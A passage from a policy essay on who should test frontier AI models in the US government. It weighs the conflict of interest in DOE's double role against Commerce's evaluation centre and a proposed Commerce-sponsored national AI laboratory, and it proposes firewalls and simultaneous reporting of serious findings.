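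### The reply that only the builders know enough

Defenders of DOE's double role usually argue that nobody else could do the testing, which is largely true for nuclear weapons. An independent agency could borrow NNSA's experts, but they would still expect to return to a DOE laboratory.

The defence is weak for most other risks. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called Commerce's centre the "right institutional home" for developing evaluations. He thinks it already has the necessary expertise. Software companies have an interest in a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation, but Commerce's record of more than 40 evaluations supports his claim about expertise.

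The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* takes a position between the two. It argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job, and proposes that Commerce sponsor a new laboratory with the same legal form as most DOE laboratories. This would give the government a second group of experts, independent of DOE. But the new laboratory would also advance the science of AI and promote the use of American AI products abroad, so it would have much the same conflict of interest as DOE.

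A smaller change might help more. DOE could leave nuclear testing with NNSA, bar people who work on a company's Genesis projects from scoring that company's tests, and send every serious finding to Commerce and the White House at the same time as the company. The experts would stay where they are, and a partner's bad result would be harder to delay.
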